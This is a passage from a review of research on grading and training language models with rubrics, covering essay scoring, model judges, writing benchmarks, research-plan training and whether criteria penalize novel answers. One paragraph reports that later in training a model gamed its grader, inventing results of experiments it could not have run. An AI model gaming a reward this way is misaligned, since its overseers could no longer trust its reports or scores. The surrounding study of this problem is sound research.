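| Natural Korean phrasing (5) | 3.89 | 2.71 | −1.18 |
| Creative expression (10) | 1.39 | 0.64 | −0.75 |
| **All 16 criteria (100)** | **53.44** | **71.79** | **+18.35** |

Spelling and register account for 44.7% of the gap. All three readers gave every model essay full marks for spelling. The students averaged higher than any model on creative content and natural phrasing, and tied with the best model, Qwen2, on creative expression. The two creativity criteria carried 20 points, but they would need to count almost six times as much for the students to close the overall gap.

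This doesn't make the total wrong. The model essays also had better evidence and dealt with counterarguments more fully, and some of the students were still in elementary school. Students' scores rose with school level, and the gap narrowed from 24.75 points in elementary school to 8.63 in high school. The rubric did not include a separate score for each essay as a whole, so we can't tell from the study whether the readers would have preferred the model essays overall.

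The students' lead in creativity is also uncertain, because the readers agreed little about it. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the reliability of one reader's score was 0.605 for the total, but 0.185 for creative content, 0.158 for creative expression and 0.091 for natural phrasing. Two readers gave the students the highest average for creative content, while the third rated Qwen2 twice as high as the students.

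The readers had also helped write the rubric after learning which essays in an earlier batch came from models. They then guessed the source of each new essay as they scored it, so they may have given more credit for creativity to essays they believed were human. The result is a useful breakdown of one rubric's total, but with only six student essays, it is weak evidence that students write more creatively than models.

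### Overall marks and marks for separate traits

*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) gives a larger comparison of the two ways of grading, using automatic essay scoring. Five open models marked nearly 40,000 essays from three collections. One collection contains essays by American school pupils, each with a single overall mark. The other two contain essays by people learning English, with separate marks for traits such as cohesion, vocabulary and grammar, three in one collection and six in the other.

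Quadratic weighted kappa measured agreement with human marks. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and it penalizes large errors more than small ones. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, reached 0.60 on overall marks, 0.41 on three traits and 0.32 on six.

Models seem to match one overall mark more easily than several separate ones. But the collections also differed in their essays, writers and marking scales, so the number of marks may not be the reason. A better test would have the same people mark the same essays both ways.

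Kucia and colleagues also compared short prompts that gave only the trait names and the scale with prompts that fully described each level. The descriptions improved all five models' agreement on overall marks. They made every model worse on the three-trait essays and had mixed results on the six-trait essays, where the best model fell from 0.32 to 0.24. Detailed descriptions seem to help a model give an essay one overall mark, but they do not reliably help it mark several traits separately.

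The models consistently marked grammar and conventions more harshly than people did. Because the error is so regular, a small set of human marks is enough to estimate and correct it. Adding the same amount to every mark corrects the average but doesn't change how the essays rank, so it would not help with a model that scored the wrong story higher.

### Professional writers and model judges

To test judges, Chakrabarty and colleagues assembled five sets of judgments, 4,729 in total, about which of two texts was better written. Experts supplied four of the sets and members of the public supplied the fifth. The table shows how often each judge chose the preferred text. Guessing would give 50%. The last column averages all five sets.

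| Judge | Human or model text | Model drafts, some edited by writers | Award-winning author or student imitating them | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.5% | 37.8% | 47.7% | 40.9% |
| OpenAI o1 | 25.8% | 39.8% | 68.7% | 51.7% |
| OpenAI o3 | 67.7% | 41.4% | 67.5% | 64.3% |
| Specially trained reward model | 99.8% | 72.6% | 67.3% | 74.3% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues trained the reward model, which is small, on about 1,000 model-written paragraphs, each paired with a version that a professional writer had edited. It learned from the writers' edits and overall scores rather than from a list of criteria.

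The reward model could have scored 99.8% just by recognizing machine prose. A program built only to detect machine-written text scored 100% on the same pairs, so the preferred text must always have been the human one. When people had written both passages, the reward model did no better than o1 or o3. Its advantage on the edited drafts is more convincing, although it was trained on examples of the same kind.

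GPT-4o chose the machine's text in more than nine out of ten of the pairs in the first column. The later o3 did much better, and current models may well have improved further, but some still show the bias. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), a paper on literature reviews, experts ranked the human drafts first. A Qwen model judging overall usefulness rated the human drafts 310 and GPT-5.2's drafts 2,490, a gap so large that the human drafts would lose practically every comparison. The same judge agreed moderately with the experts about which drafts covered the expected papers, a quality that a checklist captures well.

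*Beyond Correctness* (2025) tests judges on its WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of model-written texts in English and Chinese, ranging from poems to product manuals. The researchers removed texts with serious grammatical or factual errors and tried to match the lengths within each pair. Conventional reward models chose the preferred text 52.7% of the time. Fourteen general models, told to consider creativity, style and emotional resonance, averaged 53.9%.

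One small reward model that reasons in writing before it chooses reached 81.8% accuracy in English and 73.3% in Chinese. Two similar models reached 50 to 63%, and o3, which also reasons at length, got 48.1% in English, so written reasoning alone doesn't explain the best result. Accuracy also varied widely by genre. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly for 80.0% of the English poem pairs but only 34.8% of the script pairs. Each of these genres had 20 to 40 pairs, so some of that difference could be chance.

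The human preferences in this test came from eleven annotators who trained for eight hours to give each text an overall score from 0 to 3, using the same written descriptions of each level. A 3 meant original work fit for publication, a 2 meant competent but predictable, and a 1 meant formulaic. A pair stayed in the benchmark only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better. A judge with different but defensible taste would lose points, though the remaining pairs should be among the easier ones for a trained reader.

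These results suggest that developers probably couldn't recover skilled readers' judgment just by removing the rubric and asking a model for an overall verdict. They don't show that a rubric would do better, because neither set of tests gave the same judges criteria written for each request.

### Judging writing without a list

People have two established ways of grading creative work without criteria, and both combine many separate opinions. In comparative judgment, a judge sees two pieces of work and chooses the better one. After many judges have compared many pairs, a statistical model gives each piece a score that best explains the choices. A common version, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that

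chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(b − a))

where a and b are the two scores. Equal scores give each piece a 50% chance, and a lead of 2 gives A an 88% chance. The judges never have to decide what a 7 out of 10 means or how much the dialogue should count. The method can also rank whole groups of work, such as everything one model writes.

*Creativity Benchmark* (Bhat, Browne and Bingemann, 2025) ranks 16 language models on marketing ideas for 100 brands. 678 advertising and marketing professionals made 11,012 choices between pairs of ideas, without a rubric. The best and worst models were only 0.45 apart in log-odds, so the best would beat the worst about 61% of the time. Three ways of using language models as judges produced rankings that agreed only weakly and inconsistently with the professionals' ranking.

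Small differences like this one take many comparisons to establish. Judges comparing only the best and worst models would need to make about 80 choices before a 61% win rate was clearly different from 50%. The difference may not matter much in this case, since a 61% chance of being preferred is a small advantage.

The method's reliability also depends on who is choosing. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked 28 writers from graduate creative writing programs and 516 college-educated general readers to compare short literary excerpts. The excerpts imitated well-known authors, and each pair had one by a trained writer and one by a model. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement about writing quality was 0.41 among the trained readers and 0.08 among the general readers. The trained readers strongly preferred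 the human excerpts, while the general readers leaned toward the model's.

The preference for human writing disappeared when the researchers further trained a model on each author's books. Trained readers then tended to prefer the model's excerpts, and agreed with each other more (0.67). General readers preferred them by a wider margin, but still hardly agreed on individual pairs (0.12). The trained readers' earlier choices evidently reflected more than loyalty to human writers, since they didn't know who wrote each excerpt and their preference changed when the prose did.

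*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports a closely related experiment and examines the reasons readers gave. General readers mostly mentioned flow, clarity and whether an excerpt was easy to follow. Experts discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and sentence structure, and how these served the meaning of the whole. The model that preferred its own restaurant scene to Ernaux's had also praised its own for clarity and smooth flow.

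A rubric could list voice, imagery and sentence structure, but specifying in advance how they should work together in a particular story would be much harder. Sadler made this point by calling expert judgments configurational.

The second method is Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique. Several people who know the field independently rate a set of works for creativity, each using their own idea of what creativity is. Researchers check how closely the ratings agree and then average them. No single judge has to be very reliable, because individual quirks partly cancel out. If r is the reliability of one judge, the reliability of the average of k judges is

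k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The "creative content" item in the Korean study was close to a small version of this, because it asked for only a yes or no and did not define creativity. One reader's reliability was 0.185, and the average of three readers had a reliability of 0.405. If that estimate is right, about 18 similar readers would be needed to reach 0.8, while the total score reached 0.82 with three. The estimate is very uncertain with so few essays, but it gives a rough idea of how many readers it can take to score an undefined quality reliably.

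Neither method shows that the judges are right. The 28 trained readers were mostly students or graduates of American writing programs, aged 25 to 35, so their agreement may partly reflect what those programs teach. Experts can also all reject a new kind of work that later readers admire. When Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers and told them they had sometimes preferred a machine's work, many lost confidence in their ability to recognize good writing.

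Cost is another limit. Chakrabarty and Dhillon paid their expert readers $75 to compare ten pairs for writing quality. At that rate, one comparison for each of 4,000 training prompts would cost $30,000, and reinforcement learning needs scores for several answers to each prompt. Skilled readers are therefore more useful for checking an automatic judge than for replacing it.

### Writer-R1 and the writing benchmarks

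Despite these problems, training with rubrics produces large gains on standard writing tests. Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026), in *Writer-R1*, trained models of 4 and 8 billion parameters using criteria that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, derived from each request. Qwen3-32B proposes 15 to 20 qualities that matter for the request, merges overlapping ones until five to eight remain, and describes what an answer must do to earn each range of marks. These graded descriptions allow more room for judgment than a checklist, but Qwen3-32B still writes them before it receives any answer.

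Qwen3-32B wrote five answers to each of about 15,000 requests, and the small model was trained to imitate the answer with the best rubric score. It was then trained with reinforcement learning on about 4,000 more requests, with the weighted rubric score as the reward. Unusually, the small model is given the rubric before it writes. For new requests, a separate model supplies the rubric so that users don't have to.

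WritingBench, the main test, contains 1,000 requests in six areas, including finance, education and literature. The table shows scores out of 1 for the 4-billion-parameter model. In the rows labeled "one-step", Qwen3-32B wrote the whole rubric at once, without first proposing and merging qualities.

| Training | WritingBench score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.681 |
| Imitation without rubrics | 0.725 |
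| Imitation with one-step rubrics | 0.719 |
| Imitation with one-step rubrics, then reinforcement learning | 0.766 |
| Imitation with *Writer-R1* rubrics | 0.816 |
| Imitation with *Writer-R1* rubrics, then reinforcement learning | 0.863 |

About three quarters of the gain came before reinforcement learning, from imitating good answers with the rubric provided. How the rubrics were built also mattered, since imitation worked slightly worse with one-step rubrics than with none. On literature and art requests, the full training raised the score from 0.64 to 0.84. The 8-billion-parameter model's overall score rose from 0.713 to 0.871.

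These numbers show that the models got better at what WritingBench measures, which is close to what they trained on. Like *Writer-R1*, WritingBench generates criteria from the wording of each request. The two sets of criteria are separate, but lists derived from the same request are likely to overlap. If someone asks for a 600-word speech for a retiring colleague, both lists will probably mention the length, the audience and the colleague's achievements. Zhao and colleagues removed training requests that shared much wording with the test requests, which guards against memorized requests but doesn't prevent the criteria from being similar.

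The trained model also has a prediction of the grading criteria when it takes the test. Such a prediction can raise scores considerably without any training. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a much larger model, scored 0.796 on its own and 0.864 after revising its answers with feedback based on criteria from the *Writer-R1* rubric writer, almost the same as the trained 4-billion-parameter model. This may be a real improvement, since writers do better when they know what a reader wants, but it makes the comparison with models that saw no criteria uneven.

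Gains were smaller on HelloBench, a second test with its own scoring program. The smaller model's score rose from 0.641 to 0.700 and the larger model's from 0.682 to 0.733. The smaller model got worse at summarizing, and the larger one got slightly worse at dialogue.

Zhao and colleagues also asked four human experts to score anonymous answers. The experts' scores rose from 0.546 to 0.708 for the smaller model and from 0.592 to 0.741 for the larger, nearly as much as the automatic scores did. This is good evidence that the models had not merely learned to fool a model judge. But the experts used the same criteria and scale as the model judges and combined the scores in the same way, so we can't tell from their scores whether they would have preferred the trained models' writing without the list of criteria.

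*R²-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a plausible account of what such training improves. It separates matters of taste, which have no right answer, from faults a judge can identify, such as repetition, factual errors and straying from the request. The method teaches a model to find and fix those faults before it answers. It raised an 8-billion-parameter model's WritingBench score from 71.84 to 83.80 out of 100, above Claude Sonnet 4's 81.76. A list of criteria suits this work, which would improve much ordinary writing. But learning to fix such faults would not teach a model when to leave a scene as flat as Ernaux's.

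The 16.0-point writing gain in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* held up when judges compared the texts without a rubric, but those judges were also language models. A stronger test would ask professional writers to choose, without any criteria, between stories a model wrote before and after rubric training. Chakrabarty and colleagues ran a similar test of their own reward model, which was trained on writers' edits. Nine professional writers ranked a first draft, a random revision and the revision the reward model scored highest. The reward model's choice had the best average rank (1.58), followed by the random revision (2.09) and the first draft (2.26).

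## Research plans and strategy advice that depart from the expected approach

Rubric training has improved models' scores on ordinary writing tests, but those tests didn't check what happened to unusual work. The charge that rubrics penalize novel approaches is easier to examine in research plans and business strategies, where people can at least argue about whether an unusual approach would achieve its goal. The charge rests on a short argument:

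1. Rubric authors take their criteria from answers they already know to be good.
2. A novel answer achieves the same goal by different means.
3. It therefore meets fewer criteria than a conventional answer of equal quality.
4. Training on the scores therefore makes novel answers less likely.

A criterion can describe one way of reaching a goal instead of the goal itself, as in the rubric that assumed a clinic would send text-message reminders. A novel plan loses points only on criteria like this, so the strength of the objection to rubrics depends on how many such criteria real rubrics contain and what happens to the plans that fail them.

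### Ten criteria from each published paper

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of rubric training for research plans, took its criteria directly from known good answers. A language model read thousands of machine-learning papers. For each paper, it described a problem the researchers had faced, in wording meant not to reveal their solution, and wrote 15 criteria for judging a plan to solve it. A second model kept ten of the criteria. This produced 6,872 training problems without human labor.

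Goel and colleagues then trained a model with 30 billion parameters to write plans for these problems. It wrote eight plans for each problem, and a frozen copy of the original model graded them. The grader was given the criteria and a summary of the paper's solution, but the model writing the plans was given neither. A criterion counted as met only if the relevant part of the plan broke none of seven general guidelines, for example by being vague, poorly justified or needlessly expensive. The reward was the share of the ten criteria that the plan met.

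In early runs the plans became much longer, as in the medical experiments. Goel and colleagues therefore limited the final plan to 750 words. Any plan over the limit lost one point, the full reward for meeting all ten criteria. The model could still reason at any length before writing the plan.

Twenty-five machine-learning experts compared plans that a model wrote for 100 problems before and after training. Three experts judged each problem and had 45 minutes for each comparison. The table shows how often they chose the trained model's plan.

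| Question | Chose the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| More useful overall | 70.0% |
| Better meets the stated requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely to lead to better research results | 73.4% |
| Sounder investigation | 72.5% |
| Clearer to carry out | 43.7% |
| More feasible, with less needless complexity | 36.4% |

The experts gave these answers before they read the criteria, so the criteria could not have influenced them. This makes the result much stronger evidence than the human scores for *Writer-R1*, whose experts used the same criteria as the model judges. The result also contrasts with the medical experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, in which judges without the rubric mostly preferred the untrained model. The length limit may have helped, and so may the general guidelines, which penalized flaws that the ten criteria didn't mention.

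Goel and colleagues also stopped training early and used the plans from step 100, because from about step 120 the training grader's scores kept rising while a stronger judge's scores no longer rose with them. Plans from later steps included results of experiments the model could not have run, such as a six-month study of 50 software tools that supposedly measured a 41% gain in accuracy.

The result doesn't show that the criteria are fair to novel plans. Goel and colleagues deliberately left judgments of scientific novelty and value to the researcher who sets the goal, and told the experts that the goal's novelty was not their concern. That makes sense when the novelty lies in the question. But a plan can also answer someone else's question in a new way, and the study did not measure how the criteria treated such plans.

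The experts scored each criterion from 1 to 5 for how much a good plan needed it. A 4 meant that a good plan would probably have to satisfy the criterion. A 3 meant that the criterion described a design choice or a useful extra, and that a good plan could take another approach. The experts rated 84% of the criteria 4 or higher, so on average a good plan might reasonably skip one or two of the ten criteria on each list.

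Expert ratings may underestimate how many criteria are unnecessary. An expert who can't think of another way to solve a problem will naturally rate a criterion that describes the usual way as necessary. The ratings measure how well the criteria fit approaches that experts already know, and novel plans fall outside that range by definition.

### Trial and error as a requirement

One of the study's test problems illustrates the narrower criteria. Language models often use external software tools, such as a weather service, by following written documentation. People wrote that documentation for other people, and it is often incomplete or wrong. The task is to devise a system that automatically improves the documentation by learning from what happens when models use the tools. The system must work for many tools and keep up as they change.

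The ten criteria closely match DRAFT, a method that *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025) describes. DRAFT has a model try out a tool, rewrites the tool's documentation based on the results, and repeats this until it meets a stopping rule. About half the criteria restate what the problem asks for, such as full automation, but others add requirements. One is that the system should use trial and error, to imitate how people learn a tool through repeated use. Another is that it must explore diverse uses. A third is that it should avoid overfitting, meaning documentation tuned too closely to accidents in the data, by comparing successive versions and stopping when they hardly differ.

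The untrained model proposed recording how models use the tools in ordinary operation, searching the records for errors, and correcting the documentation accordingly. The trained model proposed a simulated user that would invent requests, try them out and record the results. Three leading models graded both plans, and on the trial-and-error criterion all three failed the untrained model's plan and passed the trained model's.

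The criterion names a particular means, the paper's own method of trial and error, but the untrained model's failure to meet it revealed a weakness that matters to the goal. One judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified this weakness while grading the model's plan on a different criterion. If the documentation describes a feature so badly that no model ever tries it, the records will never contain an attempt to use it, and the system will never detect what is missing. Trial and error solves this problem.

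The stopping rule is harder to defend, because the trained model's plan controls bad changes in another way. It sends 5% of new requests to the revised documentation and adopts the revision only if the success rate rises by more than five percent and the increase is statistically significant. All three judges failed the plan on this criterion. Claude Sonnet 4's reason was that the plan did not compare successive versions, "which is specifically mentioned in the rubric". Gemini's was that the system could make trivial changes indefinitely, although the plan's own test should block most of those.

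The plan still has a gap here. A system that runs enough tests will eventually adopt some useless changes by chance, so someone might reasonably prefer DRAFT's rule. But the criterion requires a comparison between versions, so even a plan with a flawless testing procedure would fail it.

The judges' instructions described the paper's solution as only one possible approach and allowed different design choices if the plan justified them, so they did not require this strictness. A general instruction to be open-minded may not be enough to override a criterion that names a method. Gemini's comments on two of the criteria also refer to what the reference solution does, which suggests that having it available led the judge to favor the paper's approach.

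A plan that learned only from live use could fail the criteria on trial and error, diverse exploration and the stopping rule, and so score at most 0.7, no matter how good it was. This list is one example that Goel and colleagues chose to display, so other lists may contain fewer such criteria.

### What a few narrow criteria cost in training

Training can still favor a plan whose score can't exceed 0.7, because Group Relative Policy Optimization compares each answer with the others in its group. Suppose the model writes eight plans, and one unusual plan scores 0.7 by meeting every criterion except the three that it can't meet. Early in training, the seven conventional plans are mediocre and score 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The group's mean is 0.46, and the unusual plan receives the highest advantage, +1.80, so training makes similar plans more likely.

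Once the model has learned to write conventional plans that score 0.9, the same unusual plan, still at 0.7, gets an advantage of −2.65, while each of the others gets +0.38. Training now discourages the unusual plan more strongly than it ever encouraged it. A narrow criterion therefore does more harm as the model gets better at conventional answers.

Which case applies depends partly on how strict the judge is. When the three leading models graded the trained model's plans for machine-learning problems, they counted 23% to 41% of the criteria as fully met. With judges that strict, conventional plans score well below 0.7, and an excellent unusual plan could still score higher. The human experts were more lenient and counted 79.8% of the criteria as met. With a lenient judge, conventional plans score close together near the top, so missing two or three criteria is enough to put a plan last.

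Some evidence also suggests that a plan's score depends less on the choice of approach than the argument assumes. In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 graded summaries of the papers' own solutions, which met only 24.1% of the criteria. A 4-billion-parameter model met 29.7% after rubric training. Goel and colleagues attribute the summaries' low score to missing important details. So a plan that follows the published approach earns few points unless it explains how to carry that approach out, and a detailed plan with a different approach might easily outscore a vague one with the expected approach.

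The paper-specific criteria also seem to have taught the small model something useful. When Goel and colleagues trained it with only the seven general guidelines, it met 20.9% of the criteria. Model judges who compared whole plans without the ten criteria preferred the version trained with both the guidelines and the specific criteria in 63.4% of cases, though they judged its plans more feasible in only 16.2%. Dropping the specific criteria to make room for novelty would have made the plans simpler and, in these judges' view, worse overall.

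Training can directly discourage novel plans only if the model writes some. If all eight plans in every group are conventional, the scores can make unusual plans less likely only indirectly, by making conventional ones more likely. A direct test would count unusual plans before and after training, but Goel and colleagues did not report such a count.

Research on tool use offers a rough parallel. *Toolcompass* (2026) concerns models that learn to call software tools, sometimes by trying a call, reading the error message and correcting it. One training method, MatchTIR, bases its supervision on sequences of calls known to succeed. Models trained with it made far fewer calls, but on applications they had not seen in training, they completed fewer tasks than models rewarded only for the outcome. Rewarding known sequences seems to have discouraged the exploration that models needed when those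 sequences no longer applied. The study didn't use rubrics, and the success of each task could be checked, whereas nobody can check whether a research plan succeeds before carrying it out.

### How rubric designers leave room for other approaches

Several designers of automatic rubrics try to prevent this problem in their instructions to the model that writes the criteria. Goel and colleagues told theirs to include features that any solution must have and to leave out minor details of the paper's solution, because a problem could have several valid solutions. But they also told it that each problem should test whether a researcher could arrive at the paper's specific insight. These aims conflict whenever someone could solve the problem without that insight. The stopping rule looks like a result of this conflict, since it is a clever feature of the original method, but a plan could reasonably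 do it differently.

*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed instructions. Its system drafts five rubrics, picks one, adds missing criteria and then removes bad ones. To find missing criteria, a model writes an answer that satisfies the whole current list, and a reviewer who has not seen the list says what the answer still lacks. According to the instructions, this answer is "one valid derivation among many", so a gap that matters only to someone taking the same route should not become a criterion.

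The model must also apply what Tkachenko and colleagues call the inverse test to each new criterion, by asking whether a correct answer that reaches its conclusion by a valid alternative route could still fail the criterion. If so, the model should drop the criterion or reduce its importance. The criterion about comparing versions of the documentation would probably fail this test. It would pass if it were rewritten as "explains how it will avoid harmful or pointless changes".

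They also tried having a model compare sample answers with an expert's answer and turn the differences into criteria. They abandoned this step because the criteria tended to treat the expert's particular choices as requirements and risked penalizing valid alternatives. This supports the claim that criteria taken from a single good answer tend to be too narrow, at least when a model writes them.

The inverse test is limited because it relies on the model to think of the alternative route, which is hardest for routes that nobody has tried. It also assumes that the request has a central question with a correct answer. A reader can check whether a different calculation gives the right dose, but can't yet tell whether a different business strategy would have worked.

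Rubricon's statistical check has a similar blind spot. For each criterion it calculates

edge = share of stronger model's answers that meet it − share of weaker model's answers that meet it

and removes the criterion if the result is below −0.10. A criterion that four of five strong answers and one of three weak answers meet has an edge of 0.47, so it stays. This catches criteria that favor worse answers, but only among the eight sample answers. If none of the eight takes an unusual approach, a criterion that would unfairly fail such an approach can have an excellent edge.

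*TutorCaseBench* (2026) changes the scoring rule instead of the criteria. It tests how models tutor students who refuse to work, become upset or stop paying attention. The criteria come from 300 published case studies and describe what helped a particular kind of student. Each immediate reply has about three criteria and succeeds if it meets any one of them. The researchers reason that the criteria are alternative solutions to the same difficulty, and that requiring several at once could favor broad, abstract replies over those that apply one approach well.

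This is the disjunctive rule Sadler described, and it suits situations where good answers differ in kind. A tutor who calms a frightened student by offering a choice of tasks isn't marked down for not also proposing a break. Even with this generous rule, the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded in only 55.8% of cases.

The rule accepts three known approaches instead of one, but a new tactic that matches none of them still fails, however good it is. The rule could also be risky as a training reward, because a reply that tries all three approaches at once has three chances to match. It might work better to require every answer to serve the goal and treat the known methods as examples. For the documentation problem, one criterion could require a sound way to prevent bad changes, "such as" comparing versions or testing revisions on a few users. Goel and colleagues' judges already had instructions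 to accept other valid examples when a criterion uses those words.

It may also be possible to detect narrow criteria before using a rubric. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, list rigidity among nine ways in which a rubric can fail. They had a model play five experts on the subject, each of whom voted on whether a criterion was essential. The votes give a score from −1 to 1:

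content validity ratio = (votes for "essential" − half the panel) ÷ half the panel

With five experts, four votes give a ratio of 0.6 and one vote gives −0.6. Aich and colleagues took rubrics written by human experts and deliberately made some of the criteria rigid. The average ratio fell by about 0.34 for every quarter of the criteria they changed, so the simulated panel's votes did reflect the damage. The type of damage was harder to identify, because a program that used this ratio and 16 other measures often confused rigid criteria with irrelevant ones.

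The simulated experts were all the same model. They could detect when a criterion demanded one familiar method even though others would work, but they would be much less likely to detect that it excluded a method the model had never encountered.

### Strategies that depend on an unpopular belief

A business strategy that everyone can recognize as good tends to lose its value, because competitors adopt it too or bid up the price of whatever it requires. This is another reason a good strategy may look wrong to a well-informed reader.

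Suppose a grocer is considering a site on the edge of a town. The site will be worth £10 million if families move there and £2 million if they don't. Other grocers put the chance of that happening at 10%, so they would pay up to £2.8 million. This grocer has noticed something about the local schools and puts the chance at 60%, which makes the site worth £6.8 million. Buying it for £2.8 million gives an expected profit of £4 million. If the others came to share this grocer's estimate, the price would rise to £6.8 million and the expected profit would disappear.

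Most of the profit therefore comes from disagreeing with the majority. A grader who shares the majority's view would value the site at its price and see no reason to buy it. The grader might also be right, since most people who disagree with a whole industry are presumably mistaken.

A rubric can easily favor conventional plans. A plan based on something the industry has overlooked may have no industry data or precedents to offer, and so fail criteria such as "supports the forecast with industry data" or "cites companies that have succeeded with this approach." A rubric author could instead ask whether the plan states what would have to be true for it to succeed, explains why others disagree, and proposes a cheap way to test those conditions before spending much money. Both the grocer's plan and a conventional one could meet all of these criteria.

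Criteria that reward caution create a related problem, since a strategy usually has to commit to something. In a medical example from Tkachenko and colleagues, a user described a friend who had eaten peanuts and was struggling to breathe. Their system added a criterion that penalized stating with certainty that this was anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had said plainly that it was anaphylaxis, while Gemini 2.5 Flash had said that it could be. With the added criteria, Gemini's answer scored higher, although a physicians' rubric favored Claude's. The system then removed that criterion and several others, which restored the physicians' order. It also looks for criteria that reward hedging over reasonable assumptions and usable analysis.

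Investors and analysts have trouble evaluating unusual strategies even without a rubric. Litov, Moreton and Zenger (2012), in *Corporate Strategy, Analyst Coverage, and the Uniqueness Paradox*, measured how far firms' strategies differed from those of their peers between 1985 and 2007. They argue that an unusual strategy takes more work to understand, so fewer analysts follow the firm and investors value it less than they otherwise would. Apart from this discount, they found that unusual strategies were associated with higher firm value. Managers therefore face a paradox, because the strategies with the most potential are also the ones that investors and analysts are least willing to examine.

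The evidence is observational, and successful firms may be freer to do unusual things. It also concerns whole companies that had already carried out their strategies, not a few pages of advice. Still, the mechanism could apply to model judges. A judge can easily check a conventional plan against its existing knowledge, but it has to assess whether the reasoning behind an unusual one holds. A judge that reasons in writing before it scores might do this, but a small, cheap judge that answers yes or no to thirty criteria has little opportunity to.

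### Professional work judged with and without a list

ProfBench and GDPval both test professional work but grade it differently. ProfBench includes tasks in consulting, finance, physics and chemistry, and grades answers against detailed criteria written by professionals in each field. GDPval, which OpenAI published in 2025, covers 44 occupations. For its main results, experienced professionals compared a model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which, and chose the better one.

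GDPval's method can credit an unexpected solution if it convinces the professional reading it. ProfBench is more useful to a developer trying to improve a model, because it shows what each answer got right and wrong.

Graders also disagree fairly often in blind comparisons. OpenAI reported that human graders agreed with each other on GDPval about 71% of the time. When two professionals disagree, one may have recognized an unusual merit that the other missed, or the two answers may be so close that the choice is almost arbitrary, and the agreement rate doesn't show which.

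Different lists written for the same task can produce different rankings of the answers. Tkachenko and colleagues scored models' answers to ProfBench tasks with both the experts' rubrics and their own automatic ones. The correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means identical order and 0 means unrelated, averaged 0.42. That was better than the 0.35 from the first draft they selected, but still moderate. Some of the disagreement must come from errors by the judge and faults in the automatic lists. Some may come from different but defensible ideas about what a good answer should include, in which case an unusual answer's score would depend partly on whose list the judge used.

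Rubrics written by experts can also give the most weight to the wrong criteria. Aich and colleagues examined such rubrics for GDPval tasks and for Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. In 10 of the 48 rubrics, the criteria that the simulated panel considered less essential tended to carry more weight. An answer can fail what matters most on such a rubric and still score well. The weighting also penalizes an unusual plan that gets the essentials right but omits the customary extras. However, this finding again depends on a model's opinion of what is essential.

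Neither test was designed to examine novelty. GDPval's tasks are defined pieces of work, such as a report or a spreadsheet, and a professional may reasonably prefer the version a client would expect. Comparing the two tests can't show whether novel strategies fare better under overall judgment than under listed criteria, because the tests use different tasks and answers. Researchers would need professionals to judge the same plans both ways and mark which ones took an unusual approach.

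### Grant reviewers also mark down novelty

Critics of lists assume that a reader without one would treat a novel answer more fairly. The best evidence against that assumption comes from an experiment in medical research funding. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan, Lakhani and Riedl (2016) ran a real competition for research grants at a leading university and assigned reviewers to proposals at random, producing 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. The random assignment matters because an editor or official might send strange proposals to unusually harsh or generous reviewers in ordinary grant review.

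Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. They also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own field, perhaps because they could see more of the faults. Boudreau and colleagues think novel proposals probably scored lower because experts with limited time and knowledge systematically misjudge new ideas. They also considered whether reviewers were protecting their private interests or just scoring unfamiliar proposals more erratically, but neither explanation fit the pattern.

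These reviewers were experts who read the whole work, as supporters of overall judgment recommend, without a detailed checklist drawn from a known good proposal. They still gave novel proposals lower scores. Replacing a rubric with an overall score could therefore fail to help novel plans, or even hurt them. Training a judge on experts' overall preferences would presumably teach it the same aversion to novelty.

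The low scores may not all have been mistakes. Highly novel proposals could have been worse on average, since untested ideas often fail for reasons that experienced reviewers can anticipate. Settling this would require funding a random selection of proposals and waiting for the results. The experiment also concerns medical research, and reviewers of business plans or stories might be more welcoming of novelty. But it rules out the simple claim that only lists of criteria penalize novelty, since the human reviewers also gave highly novel proposals lower scores.

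A narrower objection still holds. A good explanation can persuade a reviewer who dislikes an unfamiliar method, though this happens less often than it should. But when a criterion names a method, a proposal that uses a different one can't get those points however well it explains the choice, as long as the judge applies the criterion as written. The tested documentation plan lost its point this way. In training, the model loses the point every time it tries that approach, and the loss grows as the conventional answers improve.

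Lists are also easy to correct. Someone who notices that a criterion demands a comparison between versions can reword it in a minute, and some training methods revise their criteria as they go. A reviewer's aversion to novelty is harder to correct and may not be visible in any single score. The objection to lists is therefore strongest when a model derives the criteria from one good answer and nobody checks them, as is the case for much of the training data in current use.

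Goel and colleagues' method could directly test whether grading against listed criteria penalizes plans that take a different approach. Researchers often publish different solutions to the same problem. Someone could take the criteria from one paper, use them to grade equally detailed plans based on that paper and the others, and ask experts who have not read the criteria to judge the same plans. If the experts rated the plans about equally but the plan from the source paper scored much higher on the criteria, the difference would measure how many points a plan loses for solving the problem another way.

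## Whether shared criteria make outputs more alike

Training on a rubric could make a model's answers more alike even if the rubric scored every unusual answer fairly. The argument is that a judge scores every answer to a request against the same list, so training makes answers that fit the list more likely, until the model writes little else. Models from different developers would also become more alike if they were trained on the same rubrics, and many researchers already share RubricHub.

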